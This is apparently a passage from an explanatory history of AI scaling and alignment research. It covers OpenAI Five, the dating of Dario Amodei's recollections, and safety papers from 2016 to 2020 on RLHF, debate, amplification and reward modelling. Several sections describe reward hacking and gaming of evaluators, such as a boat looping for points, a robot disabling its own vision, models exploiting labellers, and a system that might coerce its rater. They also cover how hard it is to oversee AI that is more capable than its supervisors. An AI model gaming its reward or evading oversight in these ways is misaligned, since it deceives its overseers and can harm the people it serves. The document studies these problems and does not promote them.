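Altman drew a larger conclusion from Dota than the team did. In *Reinforcement Learning Progress*, he described reinforcement learning as an important step towards general intelligence, and said that it could solve extremely hard problems given enough compute and "a really good simulated environment". The simulator is an important condition. Dota meets it because the game is a computer program and therefore its own perfect simulator. OpenAI could run as many copies of Dota as it could pay for, but a company can't run copies of a hospital to find out which decisions kill patients.

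OpenAI Five also practised far more than any person could. Brockman told PCGamesInsider.biz that a human might need 20,000 hours to reach professional level. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years come to about 400 million hours, or 20,000 times as much. According to New Equipment Digest's *Bot Conquers E-Gamer Teams in AI Breakthrough*, the games researcher Jonathan Schaeffer objected that needing so much practice limited what the method could do, because people learn from very few examples and generalise at a higher level. OpenAI agreed that the next challenge was to reduce the amount of experience needed. Needing so much practice matters less when a lab can train a system once and then copy it, but only for tasks where that much practice is possible.

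OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes. The team tried to extend it to 25, and it played the new ones at roughly the level of the top 5% of players, but it didn't improve fast enough to reach professional level before the match with OG. Hand-written rules still decided which items to buy. The project showed that one training method could work on both a game and a robot hand, but each network still had a single skill. GPT-1, which OpenAI released in the same month as OpenAI Five, could adapt to a dozen different tests after training on novels, which made it the more important result for anyone trying to forecast AGI.

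Reinforcement learning also needed people to decide what to reward. OpenAI Five earned points for kills, money and other signs of progress that human players watch. When the team rewarded a one-on-one bot only for winning, the bot learned about ten times more slowly and its progress partly levelled off. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that having to design an objective slows reinforcement learning, whereas next-word prediction provides a ready-made one. A badly designed reward can also teach the wrong behaviour, as happened with the boat in the racing game.

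### Reinforcement learning on language models

Labs have since combined the two approaches by first training a model to predict text, then using reinforcement learning to make it better at solving problems. Amodei has claimed that this second stage scales like the first. As evidence, he told Patel in February 2026 that other companies had published results in which each tenfold increase in training time added about the same number of points to a model's score on mathematics contests. He said Anthropic had seen this on a wide variety of tasks.

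Patel pointed out that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning comparable to the ones for text prediction, which cover many orders of magnitude, so outsiders had to take Amodei's word for much of this. Rising test scores must also level off eventually, because no model can score more than 100%.

The new approach answers some of the objections to Dota better than others. A language model learns a great deal before reinforcement learning begins, whereas OpenAI Five started from random parameters and knew only Dota when it finished. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer easily, and this largely fills the role that a perfect simulator played in Dota. The most impressive AI results of late 2026 came from those two fields. Amodei was almost certain in February that training on checkable tasks would also improve performance on others, and said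 it was already doing so. He was slightly less sure about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

The objection about practice has held up best. Patel, paraphrasing Sutton, argued that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data, compute and specially built exercises to learn how to use a spreadsheet. Amodei conceded that people learn from far less, but called this a puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He suggested that training does part of what evolution did for the human brain. He expects broad practice to produce general ability, as it did when OpenAI moved from training GPT-1 on novels to training GPT-2 on the web, so the exercises aren't meant to teach every skill separately. Companies now build practice versions of ordinary office software for models to train in. This is close to what Altman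 imagined in 2018, except that the models can already read before this training starts.

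## Whether the founders' recollections can be trusted

Most of the evidence that scaling trends convinced Amodei comes from Amodei himself, speaking between 2023 and 2026 about the years 2014 to 2020. By then he knew how things had turned out, and he ran a company that depended on the trends continuing. He has told the story at least six times, and the dates don't agree. The dates matter because the trend-first account depends on the order of events. If Amodei was already working on safety when he came to believe in scaling, that belief can't have led him to start.

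Amodei told the story to Patel in 2023, to Fridman in 2024, to Big Technology in 2025 and to Patel again in 2026. Amodei and Midha (2023) went over the same years in *Improving AI*, before an audience of company founders, for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In early 2025 Amodei gave another version to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

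| Subject | Amodei's later accounts | Records from the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's remark that models "just want to learn" | To Patel in 2023: just before OpenAI began. To Fridman in 2024: 2016 or 2017 | None public |
| The "Big Blob" memo | To Patel in 2026: 2017, when GPT-1 "had just come out" | OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018; the memo is unpublished |
| Becoming convinced of scaling | To Patel and Fridman: 2014 to 2017. To Midha: GPT-2 in 2019. To CFR: 2019 and 2020. To Patel in 2026: still 50/50 in 2019 | The July 2017 interview with Wiblin mentions no scaling trend; "AI and Compute" appeared in May 2018 |
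| Speech results at Baidu | To Fridman: not measured precisely. To Big Technology: "very smooth trends" | The Deep Speech 2 paper of December 2015 reports measurements |
| Taking safety seriously | To CFR: after recognising scaling in 2019 and 2020 | The 2013 meeting with MIRI; *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016; full-time safety work by July 2017 |

### Sutskever's remark and the memo

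Amodei could plausibly have met Sutskever in 2015. Big Technology reports that both men attended a dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park, where Musk gathered leading AI researchers shortly before he decided to fund OpenAI. Amodei considered joining the new lab but was unsure about it and went to Google. When he told the story to Fridman, however, he placed Sutskever's remark around 2016 or 2017 and said it made him start to believe in scaling, "or at least confirm my belief".

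The two tellings use nearly the same wording, and both compare the remark to a Zen koan, but their dates differ by a year or two. Sutskever may have said it often. Amodei may also have heard it in 2015 and taken it seriously only after working beside Sutskever for a while. If it persuaded him in 2015, he had a reason to think the speech results were general before he co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, whereas if it persuaded him in 2017, he was already working mainly on safety.

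The memo's date has a similar problem. Amodei told Patel that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, and that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it down. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, but Amodei worked there and could have known about it earlier. GPT-1 is a transformer, and Google researchers published that design in June 2017, so Radford could have had early results in the second half of that year. Amodei told both Fridman and Patel that Radford's work dates from 2017. He may have used "come out" loosely to mean that a colleague had got something to work.

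Other details he gave in 2026 suggest different dates for the memo. He recalled that Sutton published "The Bitter Lesson" a couple of years after it. The essay appeared in March 2019, which fits a memo from 2017 better than one from the summer of 2018. But he also mentioned AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, among the projects of "those days," and DeepMind first showed AlphaStar in January 2019. He may be merging several years into one period, as people often do.

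A memo from 2017 would be a real forecast, written before any GPT model was public and at about the time Baidu published its study of four tasks. A memo from after June 2018 would be weaker evidence of Amodei's foresight, because it would generalise from an existing success, though it would still be impressive because GPT-3 was two years away.

### When he became convinced

Amodei gave two different turning points in 2023. He told Patel that his view formed gradually between 2014 and 2017 and that GPT-1 convinced him. In Amodei and Midha, posted by Andreessen Horowitz that September, he said that "the moment was actually GPT-2 in 2019". Midha had asked what gave him so much confidence in the scaling laws towards the end of his five years at OpenAI, when everybody else thought they were crazy. Midha was assuming that a particular moment late in that period had convinced Amodei, which may have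 shaped his answer.

He then described how people disagreed about GPT-2. Given five English sentences with their French translations, it would translate a sixth very badly. Some people saw a bad translation program, but Amodei and his colleagues saw a model that had picked up the pattern from the prompt, and they could think of no reason why a bigger model wouldn't do it better. The poor French scores in the GPT-2 paper support this memory.

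His latest account is also the least confident. In 2026 he told Patel that when he "first saw the scaling back in 2019" he wasn't sure, and put the odds at about even. Taken literally, this contradicts the story about Baidu. It makes more sense if he meant the curves for language models.

The dates fit together fairly well if they refer to different beliefs. Amodei could have believed by 2017 that larger networks do better at almost any task, concluded from GPT-1 that text was the best thing to train them on, and still have thought in 2019 that the chance of this leading to human-level AI was only 50%. When a belief grows gradually, a person asked to date it will pick whichever stage suits the question. This reading is charitable, but it weakens the trend-first account, because the belief that matters most for AI risk is the one about human-level AI, which he dates latest and held least firmly.

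His accounts of coding are harder to reconcile. He told CFR that in 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that within five years AI models would earn billions of dollars, talk like people and help write code. But he told Midha that what "really surprised" him about GPT-3, in 2020, was that it could write simple Python programs, which nobody had tried to teach it. By his estimate, Python made up only 0.1% to 1% of the text OpenAI had collected from the web, and he concluded that with more of it, models would become very good at reasoning. He could have predicted coding by 2024 and still been surprised to see it begin in 2020. But the surprise is the more believable memory because it's less flattering, and OpenAI has published no list of predictions from 2019 that could confirm the other.

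He has even given two accounts of reading Kurzweil. He told Patel that AI seemed far away when he read Kurzweil around 2005. He told Midha that near the end of his undergraduate degree he looked carefully at the growth of computing power, read Kurzweil, and felt that AI "was really going to go somewhere", though he didn't know how to work on it. Both accounts can be true, but the one he gave Midha is closer to what his school friend remembers, and it makes the ideas he met before Baidu look more important.

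### Speech results and the start of the concern about safety

The record mostly supports the stronger claim about the speech results. Amodei told Fridman that he didn't measure things precisely at Baidu, but later in the same conversation he described asking what would happen if a network had 50 million parameters instead of 30 million, and said "let's plot some graphs". The Deep Speech 2 paper shows that the team measured error at different model sizes and amounts of data. His remark about not measuring precisely may refer to his first informal experiments, a year before the paper. He didn't invent the trend afterward, though "very smooth" is a generous description of five measurements that don't quite fit a power law.

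Dario Amodei's account to the Council on Foreign Relations of how he came to worry about AI safety conflicts with the record. He said that he and his future co-founders recognised the scaling hypothesis in 2019 and 2020, and that their "second realization" was that such an important technology had to be built properly. But he had argued with MIRI about AI catastrophe in 2013 and co-written *Concrete Problems* in 2016. In July 2017 he told Rob Wiblin that he had joined OpenAI partly because it was a good place to think about safety, and that safety was his main work there.

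He also told CFR that the scaling results first made the group realise that AI would probably have serious consequences for national security. In 2017 he had already told Wiblin that a country whose views weren't aligned with humanity might misuse a safe AGI.

Amodei was explaining to a foreign policy audience why a group left OpenAI, so "we" may mean that group and the "realization" may concern how to run a company. Some of his co-founders may well have taken up safety after scaling. But as a history of his own thinking, his recollection puts events in the wrong order, and the trend-first account depends on that order.

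### What Amodei believed in July 2017

The best record of Amodei's views before GPT-1 is his conversation with Wiblin, which 80,000 Hours published on 21 July 2017. He mentions that a June paper he co-wrote had come out about three weeks earlier, so they probably recorded it in early July. The transformer was then less than a month old. He had no company of his own to promote and couldn't know which of his opinions would turn out to be right.

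Amodei gave no date for AGI but said it "definitely will eventually happen". He said nobody knew whether a machine would shoot past human level once it got there. He called safety work a precaution and thought things would probably turn out totally fine. To explain why they might not, he gave the example of self-driving cars, which he said had been 99.9% safe for almost a decade but needed to be 99.999% safe. An AGI would act in a far wider range of situations than a car, so testing it to the same standard would be much harder.

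Near the end, the conversation turned to careers, policy and whether AGI should come sooner or later. He said that "we're relatively early in the game", called the policy questions around AGI "distant problems", and planned to keep doing research until AGI arrived, "whenever that is". He did not say that AGI was close, though these topics gave him several chances to. He thought more time was always good for safety, but that the hardest problems might be solvable only in the last couple of years before AGI, in which case a delay would just postpone the rush to solve them.

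Amodei's remarks about politics suggest a shorter horizon than the word "distant" does. He said that a couple of years earlier he had often argued that it would be good to build AGI soon, because the world was fairly peaceful. After a year of political instability he was no longer sure, and said it depended on whether the instability would pass in a few years. Someone who expected AGI in a century would have no reason to care about that. He was also in his mid-thirties and expected to still be working when AGI came. His remarks are compatible with AGI in ten years or in forty.

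He never said that making networks larger would lead to AGI, and some of his remarks fit poorly with the "Big Blob" hypothesis. He called reinforcement learning the only method that came close to capturing how people pursue goals over years, and advised a 17-year-old beginner to start by reproducing papers about it. He didn't mention language models. He also raised the possibility of future systems in which neural networks supply intuition and a layer of formal logic on top draws conclusions without error. Someone already convinced that new techniques hardly matter would have had little reason to bring this up.

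In 2017, even Amodei's account of his speech recognition work at Baidu emphasized failure. He told Wiblin that the work had shown him that neural networks are "very unevenly powerful", because they fail without warning on unfamiliar accents. In later accounts, he said it had taught him that they improve smoothly. Both are true, since average error can fall steadily while a system still does badly for some speakers.

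He may have had reasons other than disbelief for not mentioning scaling. He told Wiblin that safety researchers shouldn't make every other word they say "AGI", because nobody could yet build one to study. According to Big Technology, some colleagues at OpenAI later thought him too keen on keeping the technology's potential secret. Scaling does come up in jefftk's notes from a talk with him the same month he spoke to Wiblin, as something that would raise the risk if it turned out to be most of what AGI needed. So he was considering the possibility, but as an open question.

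Sutskever was surer in private. On 12 July, within about a week of the interview, he told Musk that OpenAI would need to increase its hardware spending exponentially each year, according to emails that OpenAI published in 2024. He also estimated that AGI would require less than $10 billion of hardware. Some of the lab's leaders were therefore discussing the scaling view, but this doesn't show that Amodei shared it.

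Ten months later his public position had changed. In "AI and Compute", published on OpenAI's website, he and Hernandez argued that the growth in training compute was a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. This puts the shift between July 2017 and May 2018, when Radford was probably working on GPT-1. That timing fits what Amodei told Patel and Fridman about GPT-1 better than it fits the later dates he gave Midha and CFR.

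### How honest memories go wrong

The most obvious danger in trusting the founders' recollections is hindsight bias, the tendency, once people know how something turned out, to think that they had expected it all along. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. After the visits, they asked the same students to recall their estimates. Although the students had no reason to lie, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't.

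Amodei remembers predicting in 2019 what models would be doing in 2024, but hindsight bias could easily have produced that memory. Clark may show the same bias. He told Big Technology that the strangest thing about Anthropic's early days was "how inevitable so much of it felt to people on the inside", though by Amodei's own estimate the odds had been 50-50 a year or two earlier.

Hindsight bias doesn't fully explain Amodei's recollections. It should make him remember being more confident than he was, but his most recent account, the 50/50 estimate, is also his least confident. That estimate still helped the argument he was making in 2026. He went on to say that he was now at 90%, and a low starting point makes the rise look like the result of evidence.

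Retelling distorts recollections in a different way. In *John Dean's Memory*, the psychologist Ulric Neisser (1981) compared the Watergate testimony of Nixon's former White House lawyer with secret recordings of the same meetings. Dean had given the Senate detailed accounts of particular conversations, but much of the detail was wrong. He had moved remarks from one meeting to another and overstated his own importance. But he was right that there had been a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it. Amodei's story about Sutskever looks much the same, with a reliable gist but polished wording and an unreliable date.

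People also tend to leave out the bets that failed, and interviewers naturally ask about what they got right. In 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that he had been really excited about Universe, an OpenAI project for training AI systems on thousands of games and websites by having them look at the screen. Universe had to run many copies of a system out of step with one another, which worked badly with the learning methods, and OpenAI was scaling the project back. When Amodei told Patel where he had seen the scaling pattern, he named Dota and robotics but not Universe. He did admit in the same interview that he had been wrong about most things, and said that being right about 10% puts a person well ahead of many others.

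OpenAI gave its own recollections during a lawsuit. In March 2024 it said that it had realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of compute. In December 2024 it traced the discovery to its work on Dota, again under the heading "early 2017", but the messages it cited were from 13 June and 12 July. The discovery may have come earlier than the messages. An early date also helped OpenAI's case, because it made the need for a for-profit company look like the result of research.

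### Which evidence deserves most weight

The technical papers are the best evidence of what researchers had seen by a given date, but they contain little about what anyone feared. Private messages and notes are better evidence of that, provided the reader considers who they were written for and who chose the extracts. Musk's side quoted Brockman as concluding, in his notes of November 2017, that the founders "truly want" a for-profit company. OpenAI later published more of the notes, in which Sutskever said that his preferences were "not set in stone" and that he could be happy with a nonprofit. Hindsight can't distort public statements made at the time, such as the interview with Wiblin, but the speaker may have been holding something back.

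Later recollections deserve the most trust when they embarrass the speaker or when an older record supports them. Amodei's memory of wondering in 2020 whether more scaling was the best path is embarrassing to him, and an older record supports his memory of the Baidu trends. Diamos backs him up about Baidu, but Diamos, like Amodei, was speaking after scaling had succeeded, and he was speaking to a journalist who was profiling Amodei. Remembered forecasts that came true deserve the least trust when no document from the time supports them.

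By this standard, it's well established that Amodei had seen speech recognition errors fall with scale by 2015 and was working on safety by 2016. He likely became convinced of scaling in 2017 or 2018. How soon he expected AGI before then is mostly guesswork.

Unpublished documents could settle much of this. The file history of the "Big Blob" memo would show when it was written, and OpenAI's training logs would show when Radford first had results for Amodei to see. Messages between Amodei and Sutskever from 2015 to 2017 might contain the first use of the phrase "just want to learn". The most useful records may belong to Open Philanthropy, which Amodei was advising on AI by March 2017. Open Philanthropy was trying to judge whether transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, so it would have had good reason to ask him for a numerical estimate and record his answer.

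## Alignment research designed for more capable systems, 2016–2020

Between 2016 and 2020, Amodei, Christiano and their colleagues published a series of papers on controlling AI systems much stronger than any that existed. The papers are also evidence of what the researchers believed, since people rarely spend years preparing for machines they don't expect anyone to build. The researchers seldom said when they expected such systems, but they had to explain what sort of system they were preparing for.

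### Five problems with a cleaning robot

The series began with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which dealt with accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. The team illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
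- Reward hacking: a robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and nobody has time to check every decision.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that were safe in the office are dangerous on a factory floor.

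Side effects and reward hacking come from giving a system the wrong goal. Oversight becomes a problem when people know what they want but checking for it often is impractical. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the goal is right.

Obvious fixes tend to create new problems. A robot that loses reward for any change in its surroundings will also resist changes that people make. Penalising the robot's influence over events can also fail, because one standard measure of influence counts only how many distinct outcomes a system can choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the robot very little influence, because the robot can only press it or not.

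When Wiblin asked Amodei in 2017 why he had written the paper, he talked about the failures of neural networks, mainly the speech recogniser that did terribly on unfamiliar accents. He also recalled that, during his time at Google, the company's photo software had labelled a picture of a Black user as a gorilla. Most of the people in its training photos were white, and the network's output gave no indication that the picture was unlike those it had been trained on. Amodei's work at Baidu therefore did contribute to his interest in safety, but the recogniser's failures mattered at least as much as its steady gains.

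Amodei was looking for problems that weak and powerful systems share, and such failures fit. A photo labeller given unfamiliar faces has the same basic problem as an AGI that learns in a simulation and then has to act in the real world. Researchers could test remedies on weak systems and update them as systems became more powerful. He admitted to Wiblin that the final systems might be so different that the work would be irrelevant to safety, but he accepted that risk because the work would still be useful machine learning.

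In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei and colleagues named three trends that made accidents more important: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. They didn't mention larger networks or falling error, and they used speech systems as an example of AI with little potential for harm, because such systems only give people an output to use or ignore. This fits poorly with the view that scaling trends prompted the concern, since the paper came out six months after Deep Speech 2. But they were writing for machine learning researchers who disliked speculation about superintelligence, and they said they wanted to avoid it. A forecast based on scaling curves for speech recognition would have put off the same readers.

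### Reward hacking

Of the five problems, reward hacking is the most closely tied to growing ability. A designer who notices that a robot uses a lot of bleach when it cleans well might reward it for using bleach, and the robot could then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In an older experiment, researchers used simulated evolution to design a circuit that would keep time, but the resulting circuit worked as a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

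The boat that circled a lagoon instead of finishing its race came from a game in OpenAI's Universe project. Amodei wanted the boat to finish quickly, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the way, and he couldn't change the scoring. The lagoon was full of targets, and hitting them also made the boat go faster. Amodei told Wiblin that circling there was in one sense the correct solution, because it earned the most points. He worried that a small change in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour, and that a person can read the scoring rule without foreseeing the behaviour it will produce.

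Amodei and colleagues thought reward hacking had received little study because a system may need to be quite sophisticated to do it dangerously. They expected it to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. They were particularly concerned that a system rewarded by a person could gain reward by coercing or harming that person. More capable systems are better at avoiding accidents, but they also search better and so find more of the loopholes in their instructions. Researchers who expected large gains in capability therefore had reason to study loopholes early.

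### Preparing for AI built from known methods

Christiano connected alignment research more explicitly with progress in AI. In November 2016 he discussed what he called "prosaic" AGI, which would match human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, and gave it more than a 10% chance. He thought one lesson of the previous 30 years was that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation do surprisingly well compared with methods that require people to understand thinking.

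He expected developers to train such a system by reinforcement learning, which needs a reward that a computer can easily calculate. His example was an organisation run by software and trained to maximise profit. It might beat human companies at making cheap goods, but also at lobbying, manipulation and extortion. Nobody knew how to train it to do what its shareholders actually wanted. Developers could agree to use only weaker, controllable systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

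Christiano disagreed with the usual reply that researchers would understand the problem better once AGI was closer. He argued that prosaic AGI, by definition, holds few surprises, so waiting would teach them little. Even if the right approach depended on some unknown detail of the design, they could guess it. If their best guess had a one-in-three chance of being right, knowing the answer beforehand would make the work at most three times as efficient. He added that if the problem turned out to be impossible to solve, finding out early would be extremely important, because safety would then depend on persuading developers to hold back.

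He thought that if known methods were enough, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as valuable if such AI came within 15 years as if it came later. These estimates strengthened his case, so he could justify his choice of research without believing that prosaic AGI was likely.

This argument is the closest to the scaling view in any document from 2016. Christiano had worked with MIRI on logic in 2012. The success of learning algorithms gave him a reason to focus on neural networks instead, but it was not the source of his concern about AI.

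### Learning what people prefer

People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define or demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train a network using this ability. While the network plays a game or controls a simulated robot, a person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each moment of behaviour a score. The first network then trains by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model, and the person compares clips of its new behaviour.

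The reward model predicts that a person will prefer clip A to clip B with probability

P(A over B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total scores it gives the two clips. Suppose it gives 3 to a clip of a robot halfway through a flip and 1 to a clip of the robot falling over. It then predicts that a person will choose the flip with probability e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 88%. If the person does, the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13, and training barely changes the scores. If the person chooses the fall, the loss is about 2.13, and training moves the scores much further. Only the difference between the scores matters, as with chess ratings. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 88% to 84%.

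Christiano and colleagues tried this on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, without giving the system the true reward. With 700 human comparisons, it did nearly as well on the robot tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning trained on that reward. The Atari results, from 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. The system never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro it beat a standard method, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, while the game gave points only for actual passes.

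The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious scoring rule, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. Human judgment had become cheap enough to use in training, since 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the American minimum wage and the computing for an Atari game cost about $25.

When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes learned in Pong to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what people wanted, and the system was trained to maximize that part. Collecting new comparisons during training corrected such errors, provided that people could see what was wrong.

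Christiano wanted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mainly as a foundation. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defence of this work written after ChatGPT's release, he recalls that most machine learning researchers had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had no interest in what would go wrong when those judgments became unreliable. This is a later memory, but the papers of 2018 support it, because they addressed the problem of unreliable judgments.

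### Debate

A person can judge a backflip, but probably not a proof thousands of pages long in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to win debates in front of a human judge. Each system gives an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that said the most useful true things.

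*AI Safety via Debate* gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of the passport or the express service. The judge also doesn't need to hear every argument about both places, because each side attacks the weakest point in the other's case.

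The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to show how much a weak judge could achieve if this held. A judge who can only check finished solutions quickly can supervise problems in the class NP. If two perfect players debate in front of the same judge for enough rounds, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the much larger class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

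Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,498 primes below a million and Bob says she is lying. Alice must then give a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. They keep halving the disputed range, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test without having to count the primes.

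Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a neural network that saw only those pixels. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the player arguing for the false digit could choose misleading ones.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins if the liar can change its answer | Honest player wins if the liar must commit to an answer |
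|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one answer clearly helped. The experiment is weaker evidence about how well people could judge a machine that reasons better than they do, because the players knew more than the judge but weren't generally cleverer, and they chose pixels by searching through the judge's possible reactions. Irving and colleagues also worried that people might cling to their existing beliefs whatever the honest side says. They had built a website for debating whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and informal games suggested that lying was very hard, but they left formal tests to later work.

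Their theory also gave the players unlimited computing power, which no real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates that an honest player can expect to win with limited computation, whatever strategy its opponent uses. This fixes part of the theory but doesn't make human judges less biased.

### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried to train an AI system using a method they called iterated amplification. It resembles the way organisations solve problems that are too big for any one member. For example, a person who can't judge a plan for a city's transport system can divide the question into smaller ones, about construction costs or which neighbourhoods would lose out. Copies of the current AI answer these, and the person combines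 the answers. The AI is then trained to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a slightly better assistant for the next round.

The copies don't have to work together efficiently. If ten of them and a person do even a little better than one copy alone, the AI has something to learn from. The person's values shape which questions are asked and how the answers are combined, so nobody has to write the goal down.

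Christiano and colleagues tested this on five mathematical puzzles, with a short program in place of the person. In one puzzle, the network was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to predict where an item would end up after many shuffles. To find its position after 40, the program had the network predict where it would be after 20, and then where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. The network's answers were random at first, but it learned to answer for two or three shuffles, then used those answers to learn longer sequences.

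The network learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. The program had to demonstrate how to divide up a question only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. That is encouraging if human advice is the scarce resource. But the researchers already knew how to divide up these puzzles perfectly, and they acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can divide up a problem like transport planning.

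DeepMind's safety researchers combined the same idea with learned rewards. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training a simple AI from human feedback, using it to help people judge a more capable one, and repeating the process. For example, people training a system to write fantasy novels would otherwise have to read every draft. Earlier systems could help with tasks that are easier than writing the novel, such as summarising the plot, checking the grammar and tracing how the characters develop.

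The plan depends on two assumptions: that a machine can learn what people intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce one. Leike and colleagues couldn't rule out that small mistakes by one assistant might cause larger mistakes in the next. They reproduced a graph from Atari experiments in which a network trained against a fixed reward model. The reward model's score kept rising while the real game score collapsed. If something like that happened to an early assistant, every later system would be trained on faulty evaluations.

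### From games to language models

All of these schemes eventually needed AI that could discuss its work with people, and in 2018 no system could do that well. Christiano had hoped to apply human feedback to language models in the first half of that year. He recalls that Radford helped him build a prototype in mid-2017 with an older type of network, but that it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, started a larger team to work on language. Radford had worked with the safety team before GPT-1 came out, though this doesn't show that he shared its fears. Progress on safety at OpenAI depended on better language models, so even worried researchers had a reason to want them.

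In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They needed only 5,000 comparisons, each made by a person picking the best of four continuations. People preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original's 86% of the time. Using four times as many comparisons brought almost no further improvement.

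A model that trains only to please a reward model can drift into nonsense that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for a text, π is the probability that the new model gives the text, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the new model makes a text 100 times as likely as the original did and β is 0.1, the text loses about 0.46 points. The new model can still depart from the original's writing where the gain in reward is large enough to offset the penalty.

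Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The hired labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some labellers may have looked for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy. The researchers agreed with the labellers' choices on one set of summaries only 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The model had learned what the labellers rewarded, which wasn't quite what the researchers wanted. This was a mild example, in an actual model, of the oversight problem from 2016.

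A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) supervised their labellers more closely. The researchers gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labellers agreed with them. On the simpler task of choosing between two summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. The team collected about 65,000 comparisons and used models from the GPT-3 family.

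People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those written by the original Reddit posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the posters, the figure was 43%. A larger model trained on feedback did better than both, so the method benefited from scale. Some of the advantage came from longer summaries, but people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time after adjusting for length.

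Stiennon and colleagues, a safety team at OpenAI, worked on summarising Reddit posts to prepare for more powerful systems. A summariser's invented facts are easy to spot and do little harm, but the team expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be "more subtle and safety-critical". Amodei co-authored the paper, as he did every OpenAI paper in the series. It appeared in September 2020, about three months after GPT-3 became public, when the models the team had been preparing for seemed less hypothetical.

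### A bet on better supervision, and MIRI's alternative

All of this research assumed that human supervision has to improve as AI does. Leike and colleagues wrote that a technique which fails to keep pace with AI "can only serve as a stopgap". Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all use AI to help the supervisor keep pace. If this works, each gain in AI ability also improves people's means of controlling AI, but unreliable help may make supervisors more confident without improving their judgment.

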